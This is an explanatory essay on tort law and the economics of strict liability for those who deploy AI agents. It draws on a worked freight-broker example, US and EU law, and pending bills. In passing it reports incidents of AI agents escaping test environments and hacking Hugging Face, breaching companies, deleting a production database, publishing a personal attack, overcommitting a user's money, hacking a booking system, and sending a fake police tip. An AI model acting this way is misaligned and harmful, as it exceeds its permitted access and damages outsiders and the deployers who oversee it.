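# Does strict deployer liability make AI agents safer or just scarcer?

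## What is strict deployer liability?

Strict deployer liability is a legal rule that would make whoever puts an AI agent to work pay for the harm it does to others, however careful they were. It belongs to tort law, which lets people sue for compensation for harm even if they had no contract with the person they sue. Tort law mostly makes people pay for harm caused by carelessness. That approach fits AI agents poorly, because software that acts on its own will sometimes do damage even when everyone involved has behaved sensibly.

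In a hypothetical case, a freight broker, a company that finds trucks for other people's goods, uses an AI agent to read orders, pick trucking companies and tell a cold store which pallets to release. Two consignments in the store have reference numbers that differ by one digit, and the agent releases the wrong one. It contains salmon belonging to an exporter that has never dealt with the broker. The salmon spoils in an unrefrigerated truck, and the exporter loses $100,000.

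The broker had tested the agent for a month on old orders. It had followed the developer's instructions, kept the agent out of systems it did not need, and had an employee check a sample of the messages every day. Checking every message would have caught the mistake, but it would have cost more than the mistakes it prevented and left little reason to use an agent. Who should pay for the fish? Hawthorne suggests in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* that a rule based on reasonable care may be inadequate if such care cannot eliminate the risk to third parties.

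### Agents, developers, deployers and outsiders

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions towards a goal, such as making purchases or changing records, with little or no human approval of each step. Herbosch (2025) uses the term similarly in *Liability for AI Agents*. Some legal writers define it more narrowly. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent as a system that can do any computer task as well as a human expert, which would exclude much of the software that already causes problems.

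The developer is the company that trains the model or builds the agent. The deployer is the person or company that puts the agent to work. An outsider is a victim who has no contract with either of them, like the salmon exporter.

These roles often fall to different firms. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how a coding agent at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses, ran into a credential problem in April 2026 and deleted the storage volume that held the company's production database. Anthropic had trained the model and Cursor had built the agent around it, so both were developers. PocketOS was the deployer and also a victim. The rental businesses were PocketOS's customers, not outsiders, and could seek a remedy under their contracts.

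A developer that runs its own agent is also its deployer, as Anthropic was a few months later when it tested its Claude models. According to The Next Web's *AI agents are breaking into companies on their own* (2026), the models breached three real companies during Anthropic's tests, and an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and reached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Claude models also did the damage at PocketOS, but Anthropic was only the developer there.

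Deployers can be individuals too. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) describes a coding agent whose operator let it find bugs, propose fixes and blog about the work with hardly any supervision. When a volunteer who maintained a piece of software rejected its code, the agent reportedly wrote and published a personal attack on him. The maintainer was an outsider, but in another of Yao's cases the person affected was the deployer himself. Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to get him a speaking slot or some meetings at Davos, and while he slept it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. A rule about harm to others would not have helped him.

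### Four rules and one spoiled load

If no rule shifts a loss, it stays with whoever suffered it. The exporter therefore needs a legal ground for making somebody else pay.

Negligence is the usual ground for liability. An injurer pays only if it failed to take due care, meaning the level of precaution that a court requires. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that courts decide this level by looking at precedent, expert opinion, safety statutes and industry customs. The broker does well by all these measures, so the exporter bears the loss. The exporter could sue the developer for negligence instead, but it would have to show that the developer was careless. If the agent had cost the exporter only a sale, and the fish had not physically spoiled, the exporter might have had no claim even against a careless broker, because negligence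 law sometimes limits claims for purely financial loss.

Under strict liability, an injurer pays for the harm it caused even if it took due care. The broker must pay the $100,000 despite its month of testing. The law already applies this rule to a few activities, such as keeping wild animals and storing explosives in populated areas. The victim must still prove that the injurer caused the harm. The exporter must show that the agent's message sent its pallets to the wrong truck, which is easy enough with a written message. Proof is much harder in an example from van der Merwe and colleagues, where an AI system helps a thief steal somebody's bank login and the victim never learns that AI was involved.

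Herbosch finds strict liability necessary to give developers and deployers the right incentives where victims did not choose to deal with an AI system and could not have avoided it. But he later concludes that deployers should not face strict liability, because it is too inflexible. He thinks what a court expects of a deployer should depend on how much the developer told the deployer about the agent. His objection therefore depends partly on how much deployers can know, since he allows that in simple cases, where the deployer knows everything relevant, the ideal rule would closely resemble strict liability.

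Product liability falls on the developer. In US law, it requires payment for harm caused by a defect in a product's design, in the manufacture of the particular item or in its warnings (Gabison and Xian, 2025, *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*). Lawyers often call this rule strict, though parts of it work much like negligence. In a design case, for instance, a court may compare the design with the alternatives that existed. The exporter would then have to identify a better design, and one wrong digit among many thousands of orders does not prove that there was one. Herbosch would count inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect, which would help the exporter. The exporter would also have to persuade the court that the agent is a product, and a broker that pays a monthly fee for an online agent looks more like the buyer of a service.

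That leaves vicarious liability, under which an employer pays for an employee's wrong. If a human dispatcher had carelessly misread the number, the broker would owe the exporter $100,000 even if it had hired and supervised her well. For the employer, this is a form of strict liability, although it depends on the employee being at fault. It looks like the natural rule for software that does a dispatcher's job, and several scholars have proposed extending it to AI agents.

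### An employee that cannot commit a wrong

Under vicarious liability, an employee commits a tort and the employment relationship makes the employer liable for it. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that without a tort by the employee, there is no liability to pass to the employer. A tort is a breach of a legal duty, and the law today places duties only on persons. An AI agent is not a person, so it cannot commit a tort. The Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* compares telling AIs to follow the law with telling cows to follow it, since there is no law for either to follow.

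The same post discusses two repairs. The first is a legal fiction in which a court treats an agent's act as a wrong whenever the same act by a human would be one. That would work in the salmon example, because we know what carelessness by a human dispatcher looks like. It would work less well for an agent that copies itself, delegates tasks to the copies and deals with hundreds of people at once, because there is no comparable human conduct to judge it against. The second repair, which the post recommends, is to give agents legal duties of their own but no rights. Breaching those duties would be a wrong to which vicarious liability could attach, but this would require a considerable change in the law.

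The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group that publishes statements on how English law applies to new technology, took a similar view of vicarious liability in its draft statement on AI harms. HSF Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement* reports the taskforce's position that nobody can be vicariously liable for what an AI system does, because the system has no legal personality. An employer may still have to pay when an employee uses AI negligently. That does not help the exporter, because nobody at the broker was negligent. The taskforce's final statement, published in July 2026, largely kept the draft's position, according to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026).

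Not everyone accepts that a machine's autonomy is such an obstacle. Jones Walker, a US law firm, summarises an argument by Gervais and Nay that courts have never needed to look inside a mind to find legal intent, because they infer it from conduct. Courts also attribute intent to corporations, which have no minds. This is a good answer to the claim that a mindless thing can never satisfy a legal test of intent. It supports vicarious liability less well, because a corporation is a legal person with duties of its own and an AI agent, so far, is not.

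Even if a court got past the missing wrong, the rest of the doctrine would produce odd results. An employer controls how the work is done, whereas someone who specifies only the result has hired an independent contractor and is generally not liable for the contractor's torts. Yao argues that, by this test, a user who gives an agent a broad goal and lets it choose the means resembles a contractor's client. The deployer that supervises least would then have the best defence. Employers are also not liable when an employee abandons the job altogether for his own purposes, which lawyers call a frolic. Yao applies this rule to agents that drift away from their task, releasing the user and holding the developer responsible under product liability. An outsider could therefore lose the claim against the deployer in the cases where the agent had behaved most strangely.

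Courts might avoid the employment analogy by treating what an AI system does as the company's own act. A German court did something like this in June 2026, when it held Google liable for its AI search summaries as an expression of the company's own business activities (Schneier, 2026, *AI and Liability*). On that reasoning, the message to the cold store was the broker's own. That establishes whose act it was, but if the governing rule is negligence, the exporter still has to show that the broker was careless.

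A company that replaces a dispatcher with an agent may therefore stop owing money for the same mistake. The gap could be wider for harm that looks deliberate. Gabriel Weil, a law professor quoted in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026), warns that an agent might do something for which a person could be prosecuted, and that current law might hold nobody liable for it. Strict deployer liability would close this gap without settling what an agent is. It would also go further than an employer's liability for staff, since the exporter could recover damages even if no reasonable dispatcher would have told the two labels apart.

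### Compensation and deterrence

Liability compensates victims, and it deters harm by giving people who might cause it a reason to prevent it. One payment often does both, but either can happen without the other. If the exporter has cargo insurance, it may get its $100,000 within weeks, but the broker will pay nothing unless the insurer sues. A taxpayer-funded scheme would likewise compensate victims of AI agents without deterring deployers. A fine paid to the state would deter deployers, but the exporter would still bear the loss of its spoiled fish.

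Whether strict liability makes agents safer or scarcer is a question about deterrence. Compensation matters here only if the way victims are paid changes what deployers do. The case for putting pressure on deployers is strongest when the victim is an outsider. For example, an exporter that does not know the agent exists cannot take precautions against it, so leaving the exporter to bear the loss does not prevent any harm.

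### What "safer" and "scarcer" mean

Agents become safer when the expected harm per task falls. Expected harm is the probability of an accident multiplied by the loss it would cause. Suppose the broker's agent works in batches of 1,000 tasks, with a 2 percent chance of a $100,000 accident in each batch. The expected harm is $2,000 a batch, or $2 a task. If the broker adds an automatic comparison of reference numbers that halves the chance of an accident, expected harm falls to $1 a task.

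Agents become scarcer when people give them fewer tasks. If the broker cuts back from 50 batches a year to 25, it uses the agent less, but each remaining batch is as dangerous as before.

Total expected harm started at $100,000 a year. Either adding the automatic comparison or halving the number of batches cuts it to $50,000, and doing both cuts it to $25,000. A fall in accidents after a change in the law therefore cannot show, by itself, whether agents became safer or were used less. A single decision can also have both effects. If a broker stops using its agent for refrigerated loads but keeps using it for bricks and timber, the agent does fewer tasks, and the average harm per task falls because the riskiest ones are gone.

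Scarcity can be good or bad. Suppose a batch is worth $1,500 to the broker and nothing to anyone else, and nobody would do the work without the agent. If the expected harm is $2,000, the batch destroys more value than it creates and is better not run. But suppose the same batch also brings $800 of benefit to people who pay the broker nothing, perhaps because food reaches shops sooner. The batch is then worth $2,300, more than the expected harm, yet a broker that collects only $1,500 and must pay for all the harm will still drop it. Herbosch gives the example of AI tools for drug research, whose benefits may go largely to future patients.

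Who does the work once the agent stops also matters. If human dispatchers take over and misdirect enough loads to cause $3,000 of expected harm per 1,000 tasks, more fish will spoil when the agent does fewer tasks.

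## Is anyone strictly liable for an AI agent today?

Hardly anyone is strictly liable for an AI agent today. In the United States, as of 5 December 2026, a company that deploys an AI agent with due care will usually owe nothing to an outsider the agent harms. European law is about to become stricter, but mainly for manufacturers. Where the bills now circulating in Washington remove the need to prove fault, they mostly do so for claims against developers.

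### Negligence and abnormally dangerous activities

American tort law is mostly state law, developed by judges case by case, and its default rule is negligence. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, University of Washington law professor Ryan Calo says courts applying current law are unlikely to hold AI makers strictly liable, at least if they see AI as socially useful. A victim would instead have to show that the company was careless in testing, releasing, monitoring or safeguarding its system, which is hard while the industry is still working out what reasonable practice is. Even so, Calo thinks negligence can push companies towards better testing, as it has in computer security.

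Calo was talking about makers. Deployers face more modest questions. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit thinks courts may ask, for example, whether a deployer took reasonable care in choosing its AI vendor. The freight broker probably did. If it didn't, it would owe the exporter for the spoiled fish, since negligence covers injury and property damage, though often not purely financial loss.

Victims can sometimes prove carelessness without examining the software. Anat Lior, who teaches law at Drexel University, told Axios that if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court may reasonably infer fault from that alone. The inference is strong because a carefully made car hardly ever runs a red light. It is weaker against the broker, because even a well-supervised agent will sometimes send the wrong pallets.

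Deployers have paid for their software's mistakes, but the best-known case was decided on fault rather than strict liability, and the claimant was a customer rather than an outsider. MultiState's *Who Pays When AI Causes Harm?* describes how Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a grieving passenger that he could buy a full-price ticket and claim a bereavement discount afterwards. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal made the airline pay for negligent misrepresentation.

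The main route to strict liability without a new statute is the doctrine of abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a summary of case law that American judges often follow, sets two conditions. The activity must create a highly significant risk of physical harm, including property damage, even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common usage. The previous *Restatement* also had courts weigh the activity's value to the community, which may be what Calo has in mind when he mentions social usefulness.

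The broker's agent meets part of the first condition, because careful brokers still lose loads. But one $100,000 accident in 50 batches is a much smaller risk than blasting, and sending messages to a cold store is ordinary business. The argument better fits the companies that train the most powerful models. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) compares their work to blasting and the handling of toxic chemicals, because a high degree of risk remains even with safeguards. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, wants legislators to write this into a statute and does not seem to be relying on judges to reach the same conclusion themselves.

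Product liability claims have made more progress in court. In *Garcia v. Character.AI*, a lawsuit alleging that a chatbot contributed to a minor's suicide, the court accepted that the app could count as a product and let the claim against its developer go ahead. According to UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product*, the claims concerned defects in the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed. A similar ruling would help the salmon exporter sue the developer, but the exporter would still have to show a defect.

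### California bars one excuse

Since 1 January 2026, California has had a statute that resembles strict liability. Section 1714.46 of its Civil Code, usually called AB 316 after the bill that created it, applies to any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) quotes the central rule, which is that such a defendant cannot argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm." The word "used" covers deployers, including private individuals.

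But AB 316 only removes a defence. The victim still needs a ground for suing, such as negligence, and can recover only the losses that ground allows. If the broker were in California, it could not argue that the agent had acted on its own. But it could present its month of testing as evidence of care, and it would probably win.

AB 316 should matter more to a deployer that was careless. Suppose the broker had given its agent access to the cold store's payment system for no good reason, and the agent had then done something bizarre with it. Without the statute, the broker might have argued that the agent's behaviour broke the chain of causation between the broker's carelessness and the loss.

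Srinivasan (2026) argues that AB 316 rests on the usual assumption that behind every harm is a developer who built the system, a deployer who integrated it or a user who directed it. She wants policymakers to require systems that make an agent's actions traceable before courts have to improvise. Strict liability would not remove the need for traceability, because a victim who cannot tell whose agent did the damage has nobody to sue under any rule.

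### Europe's rule for manufacturers

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. It replaces a 1985 directive and counts software as a product, which settles an old dispute. Axios expects it to make it easier to seek compensation for defective commercial AI software.

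The manufacturer is liable if the victim proves that the product was defective, meaning less safe than people were entitled to expect. The victim need not prove carelessness. Courts may consider how the product continues to learn after release, and can presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses to disclose relevant evidence. A manufacturer can generally avoid liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. For a new kind of agent, that defence could bring back many of the questions argued in a negligence trial.

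Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damaged property and destroyed data. They cannot claim for property that its owner uses exclusively for professional purposes. The salmon exporter would therefore have no claim, both because it is a company and because it held the fish purely for business.

Under the directive, a deployer counts as a manufacturer if it develops an agent for its own use or substantially modifies someone else's product outside the original manufacturer's control. A broker that subscribes to an agent and doesn't change it is not a manufacturer.

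The European Commission had planned to pair this law with an AI Liability Directive, proposed in 2022, that would have covered fault-based claims, including those against deployers. It would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's fault had caused what the system did. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and did so later that year. Even under the directive, a deployer that took due care would not have been liable.

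In October 2020, the European Parliament asked for something much closer to strict deployer liability. Its resolution recommended that operators of high-risk AI systems pay for harm regardless of fault, up to €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for property damage. Operators included businesses that controlled and benefited from a system's use. The Commission did not take this up, so national law still governs claims against deployers, and claimants usually have to prove fault. France is a partial exception because its law has long made the keeper of a thing liable for the damage it does, without proof of fault. Lawyers disagree about whether this rule covers software, since it may not count as a thing that somebody can keep.

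### The Hugging Face break-in and the problem of intent

The most important test of American law so far involves a company that was both developer and deployer. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI announced what it called an "unprecedented cyber incident". Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that by OpenAI's account, its AI escaped from a supposedly isolated testing environment and used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability to get into Hugging Face's servers. Under strict deployer liability, Hugging Face, as an outsider, would have to prove its losses and show that OpenAI's agents caused them, and OpenAI has already publicly described most of the causation.

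The main federal hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires intent, which, as Stanciuc notes, is hard to prove for an agent acting on its own. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, described intent at a Senate hearing on 30 September as a standard written for human perpetrators. The agents themselves cannot be defendants, and it is difficult to argue that OpenAI's staff meant them to attack another company, because the staff had tried to keep them inside a sealed environment.

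The difficulty also arises with individual users. Axios reports that an Australian man asked his agent to get him into a fitness class that was already full, and the agent allegedly broke into the booking system and removed another customer. He wanted a place in the class, but that doesn't show he intended a hack. Few courts would hear a claim over a loss as small as the other customer's.

Two lawsuits over the Hugging Face incident try to avoid these problems. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a legal nonprofit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September. It argues that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). It wants the court to stop the agents from hacking again (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). OpenAI calls the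 suit completely without merit.

LASST relies on California's computer crime law, which covers anyone who "knowingly and without permission" accesses a computer system or causes someone else to. LASST cites AB 316 to stop OpenAI from blaming the agents. That may work, but it would not prove that OpenAI knew what was happening. LASST will probably need the court to attribute the agents' actions, and perhaps their knowledge, to OpenAI.

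California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, took a different approach when he sued OpenAI on 16 November. He argues that OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without the necessary safeguards, and that the resulting danger makes the company a public nuisance, roughly a threat to rights shared by the whole public. He also accuses it of unfair and unlawful business practices. According to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI officials admitted to losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta wants a court to order changes and make OpenAI give up profits from the risky practices. Giving up profits creates a different incentive from paying for harm, because the sum would depend on how much OpenAI earned rather than how much damage its agents caused.

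OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, and that it has since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports. This would be a sensible answer in a negligence case, because industry custom helps set the standard of due care. Under strict liability, the number of other labs with the same problem would not matter.

### The White House relies on lawsuits

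The Trump administration argues that existing liability law works better than new rules. Stanciuc reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that the best guarantee of safety is to have creators answer for what they build, and that David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, takes a similar view. But existing law makes creators liable only if somebody can prove carelessness, or a defect in something that a court accepts as a product. If Calo is right about the courts, existing law is less strict than Bessent's argument requires. Bessent also did not mention deployers, and it remains unclear whether the developer or the business using its model should take the blame.

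The administration has added some pressure outside the courts. On 29 September, AI executives signed a set of safety commitments at the White House that Trump called "morally binding". In October, the government's new Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to report incidents and repair any harm, after Anthropic disclosed that its models had sent a fake tip to the police during testing. Neither step gives the salmon exporter a legal claim. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, published on 2 December, still finds essential gaps in liability for agents, especially for model developers.

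### Who would pay under the pending proposals?

Four American proposals would change who pays. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026, and Representative Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the CLAIM Act six days later. The fourth is the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 model bill for legislators to adopt. None is law. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then will lapse.

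| Proposal | Who pays | Is fault needed? | Which losses count? | Would the careful broker pay for the salmon? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Developers, and deployers in a few situations | For design claims, yes | Harm from an AI system | Only in place of a developer that cannot pay or is out of reach |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Operators and developers | Yes | Damage and loss from hacking | No |
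| CLAIM Act (draft) | Developers | No | Harm from their agents | No |
| Future of Life Institute model bill | Developers of the most powerful models | No | Catastrophic harm | No |

The AI LEAD Act would declare AI a product. Durbin and Hawley's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act* explains that developers could face claims over defective design, missing warnings, broken warranties and unreasonably dangerous products. The bill is less strict than this list suggests, because its text on congress.wiki requires a victim with a design claim to show that the developer failed to exercise reasonable care. However, Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025) lists strict liability among the other claims.

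A deployer that substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it would be liable as if it were the developer. The broker did neither. But if the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the bill makes the deployer owe whatever the developer would have owed, though the deployer can try to recover the money from the developer. A broker that used an agent from a bankrupt start-up could therefore have to pay for a defect that it neither caused nor could have found. If the developer is solvent and in court, the judge must dismiss the claim against an innocent deployer.

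Even then, the exporter might be unable to sue. The bill's headings refer to harm to businesses, but the sponsors' list of who can sue includes only attorneys general, individuals and classes of individuals.

Hawley and Murphy's bill targets hacking by AI agents. It would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to address the problem of intent, and would impose both criminal and civil liability. *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, gives the main terms. An operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking. A developer would be liable if it knew or should have known that its agent was capable of hacking and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. The developer's standard is close to negligence. The operator's is more lenient, and the man who wanted a place in a fitness class would probably not be liable under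 it. Accounts differ on whether the bill has been introduced. *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* (LaCasse) describes plans to introduce it, while *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) treats it as introduced.

Trahan's draft, the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct Act, is the only one of the three congressional texts built around strict liability. It would make developers pay for harm even if they took reasonable care. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that it would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. The exporter is such a third party, so this draft would help it more than the other two would, although the broker would not owe it anything.

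The Future of Life Institute would also remove the need to prove fault, but only for very large disasters. Its model bill covers general-purpose AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and powerful enough to cause a catastrophe. The harm must reach at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage or a significant disruption of critical infrastructure, either in one event or over twelve months. Spoiled salmon loads would reach the property threshold only if 10,000 were lost in a year. Deployers and end users are exempt, and the bill would void contracts that make others cover a frontier developer's liability. A company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers needed to run it, would stay liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years.

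Other drafts cover deployers but make liability depend on fault. The Trump America AI Act, a Senate discussion draft from March 2026, would impose a duty of care on both developers and deployers to prevent foreseeable harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). Some states are considering joint liability for developers and deployers. Others offer a safe harbour, which protects companies from liability if they follow recognised risk management practices. This is nearly the opposite of strict liability, because it rewards a company for its precautions regardless of what its agent does.

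Strict liability for ordinary deployers has few advocates. LaCasse reports that one of them, Ohm, recommended it for both developers and deployers, but only for deaths and serious physical injuries connected to an AI-related cyber incident. His proposal would not cover property losses such as spoiled fish.

A forum post titled *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI* goes further and would make whoever runs a model responsible for anything it does. Google would be liable if it ran the Chinese model Kimi on its own hardware, and so would a private person who ran DeepSeek at home. The author calls this liability for whoever deploys the model, but the person who puts an agent to work often isn't the one running the model. The broker's agent, for example, runs on somebody else's servers. If the company that owns those servers counts as running the model, the broker might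 owe nothing even under this proposal.

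## How does strict liability change precautions and the amount of use?

In the standard economic model of accidents, strict liability and negligence lead to the same precautions, but strict liability leads to less use. A careful broker that became strictly liable would check its agent's messages as before but give the agent fewer orders. Whether real deployers would behave this way depends on several assumptions, some of which fit AI agents badly.

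The model comes from Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School. Economists had already worked out how liability affects the care people take. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) added how it affects the amount of a risky activity they do. Its main example is driving. A driver who takes due care will still sometimes hit a pedestrian, but under negligence he owes nothing, so he ignores that risk when deciding how much to drive and may go out on a whim. Under strict liability he pays for the accidents that care does not prevent, so he has reason to drive only when the trip is worth both the petrol and the expected cost of accidents.

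### The model step by step

*Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005) models accidents that only the injurer can prevent. Each time the injurer carries out the activity, it spends x on care. The probability of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises, but each extra dollar reduces it by less than the last. An accident causes harm h, so the expected harm each time is p(x)h. The injurer carries out the activity z times and gets a total benefit u(z), which grows more slowly as z rises because the most valuable uses come first.

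Society gains the benefit, minus the cost of care and the expected harm:

u(z) − z(x + p(x)h)

Whatever z is, the gain is largest at the level of care, k, that minimizes x + p(x)h. Beyond k, another dollar of care prevents less than a dollar of harm.

Now take activity. With care at k, carrying out the activity once more costs society k + p(k)h. That is worth doing as long as the extra benefit, written u′(z), is at least as large. The best activity level is where

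u′(z) = k + p(k)h

Under strict liability, the injurer receives u(z), spends zx on care and expects to pay zp(x)h in damages. Its expected profit, u(z) − zx − zp(x)h, equals society's gain, so an injurer that maximises profit will choose the right amounts of care and activity without a court having to work out either one.

Suppose courts applying a negligence rule set due care at k. An injurer that spends k owes nothing when accidents happen, so each unit of activity costs it only k, and spending more would bring it no benefit. If it spends a smaller amount x, it must pay damages, and its expected cost becomes x + p(x)h. Because k minimizes this sum, the cost is at least k + p(k)h, which is more than k. The injurer therefore takes due care, just as it would under strict liability. Shavell credits this result to Brown's 1973 work.

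The two rules part ways over activity. Under negligence, one more unit costs the injurer k, and the expected harm of p(k)h falls on somebody else. The injurer carries on until

u′(z) = k

Since the extra benefit shrinks as z rises, the injurer reaches this point only after passing the best activity level. The overshoot matters more when p(k)h, the expected harm that remains after due care, is large.

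Without liability, taking care costs the injurer money and saves it none, so the injurer spends nothing on care. It also increases its activity until another unit would bring it no benefit.

### The broker's five batches

Suppose the freight broker could give its agent up to five batches of 1,000 tasks a month. Without checks, each batch has a 10 percent chance of causing an outsider a $100,000 loss. For $3,000 a batch, an employee can check a sample of the messages, which cuts the chance to 2 percent. For $6,000 a batch, the employee can read all of them, which cuts the chance to 1 percent but not to zero, because the employee will still miss things.

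An unchecked batch causes $10,000 of expected harm. The $3,000 checks reduce that to $2,000, for a total cost of $5,000. The $6,000 checks reduce it to $1,000, for a total of $7,000. Due care is therefore the $3,000 sample, which has the lowest total cost.

The first batch is worth $12,000 to the broker, and the next four are worth $8,000, $6,000, $4,000 and $2,000.

| Rule | Checks per batch | Batches run | Value to the broker | Total cost of checks | Total expected harm | Net gain to society |
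|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | None | 5 | $32,000 | $0 | $50,000 | −$18,000 |
| Negligence | $3,000 | 4 | $30,000 | $12,000 | $8,000 | $10,000 |
| Strict liability | $3,000 | 3 | $26,000 | $9,000 | $6,000 | $11,000 |

Introducing a negligence rule makes the agent much safer, cutting expected harm from $10 a task to $2. Moving from negligence to strict liability leaves expected harm per task at $2. Total expected harm falls from $8,000 to $6,000 only because the broker gives up the fourth batch, so the added effect of strict liability here is to make the agent scarcer. Giving up that batch is a net gain, because it was worth $4,000 and cost $5,000 in checks and expected harm.

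The gain is small, though. Strict liability adds $1,000 to what negligence achieves, while negligence adds $28,000 to what happens without any liability. The choice between the rules matters most for agents whose mistakes are hard to catch, because the difference grows when checks work less well. If the $3,000 checks cut the chance of an accident only to 6 percent, and the $6,000 checks only to 5 percent, the cheaper checks would still be the best choice, at a total cost of $9,000 a batch. A strictly liable broker would run just the first batch, for a net gain of $3,000. Under negligence, the broker would still run four batches, because it would still pay only $3,000 for each, and society would lose $6,000.

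In a competitive market, strict liability would reduce use by raising prices. Shavell imagines taxi drivers who become strictly liable, raise their fares by the expected cost of hitting pedestrians, and carry fewer passengers. Freight brokers would add about $2 to the price of each task an agent handles, and some customers would decide the task was not worth the higher price.

It is hard to guess how many would do so. Weil argues in *Your AI Breaks It?* that AI companies should keep releasing new systems at roughly the same pace under strict liability, unless the expected harm begins to rival the benefits. That is true of the broker's first three batches. But agents also make it easy to do things that hardly matter, such as asking every trucking company for a fresh quote once an hour. These are like a drive on a whim, and if much of what agents do is like this, even a modest charge for risk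 could remove a lot of it with little loss to anyone.

### What the result depends on

The broker must have enough money to pay any award and must receive all the benefit of its agent's work. It must also care only about average results, so that the risk of one terrible month does not make it do less. Other conditions concern the courts and the victims.

Damages must equal the harm for strict liability to keep its advantage over negligence. Suppose courts awarded the salmon exporter only $40,000 of its $100,000 loss, perhaps because they refused to count lost customers. A strictly liable broker would then expect a checked batch to cost it $3,800, and it would run the fourth batch after all, eliminating that advantage. If juries instead awarded $200,000, a checked batch would cost the broker $7,000, and it would give up the third batch even though that batch is worth more than the checks and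 expected harm combined. Society's net gain would fall to $10,000, the same as under negligence.

Strict liability's advantage over negligence depends on claims being cheap to settle. In Shavell's model, nobody is liable under negligence because everybody takes due care, whereas a strictly liable injurer keeps paying for the accidents that remain. The broker's three batches lead to an average of 0.06 accidents a month, so if each claim cost about $17,000 in lawyers and court time, that would cancel the $1,000 gain from dropping the fourth batch. This does not clearly favour negligence, since real negligence cases are also expensive because lawyers spend much of their time arguing about what due care was.

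As before, the effect also depends on who takes over the work that the agent gives up. The broker already pays when a dispatcher is careless, so the only dispatcher mistakes it doesn't pay for are those made by careful dispatchers. If those mistakes caused $1,500 of expected harm in the fourth batch, society would be $500 worse off without the agent.

Finally, the victims must be outsiders, or at least people who do not know the risk. Shavell gives the example of restaurants that sometimes poison their customers despite keeping a clean kitchen. Under negligence, customers bear that loss. If they know how likely it is, they treat it as part of the price and eat out less, so the activity level is right without strict liability. Likewise, a broker's customer who knew that each task carried $2 of uncompensated risk would treat a $3 task as costing $5. Customers who underestimate the risk buy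 too much. The salmon exporter buys nothing from the broker, so it cannot respond to the risk by buying less. Weil (2025) similarly argues in *The Case for AI Liability* that users who get hurt can take their business elsewhere, but third parties have no such leverage.

### When strict liability also adds care

Strict liability and negligence lead to equal care only if courts know what due care is and can tell whether the injurer took it, and neither condition is certain to hold with AI agents.

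Suppose a court finds that hardly any other freight brokers check their agents' messages and concludes that due care requires no checks. The broker will then behave as if there were no liability. It will run five unchecked batches, and society will lose $18,000. A strictly liable broker would buy the $3,000 checks anyway, because they save it $8,000 in expected damages. Strict liability therefore has a serious advantage while industry practice is unsettled.

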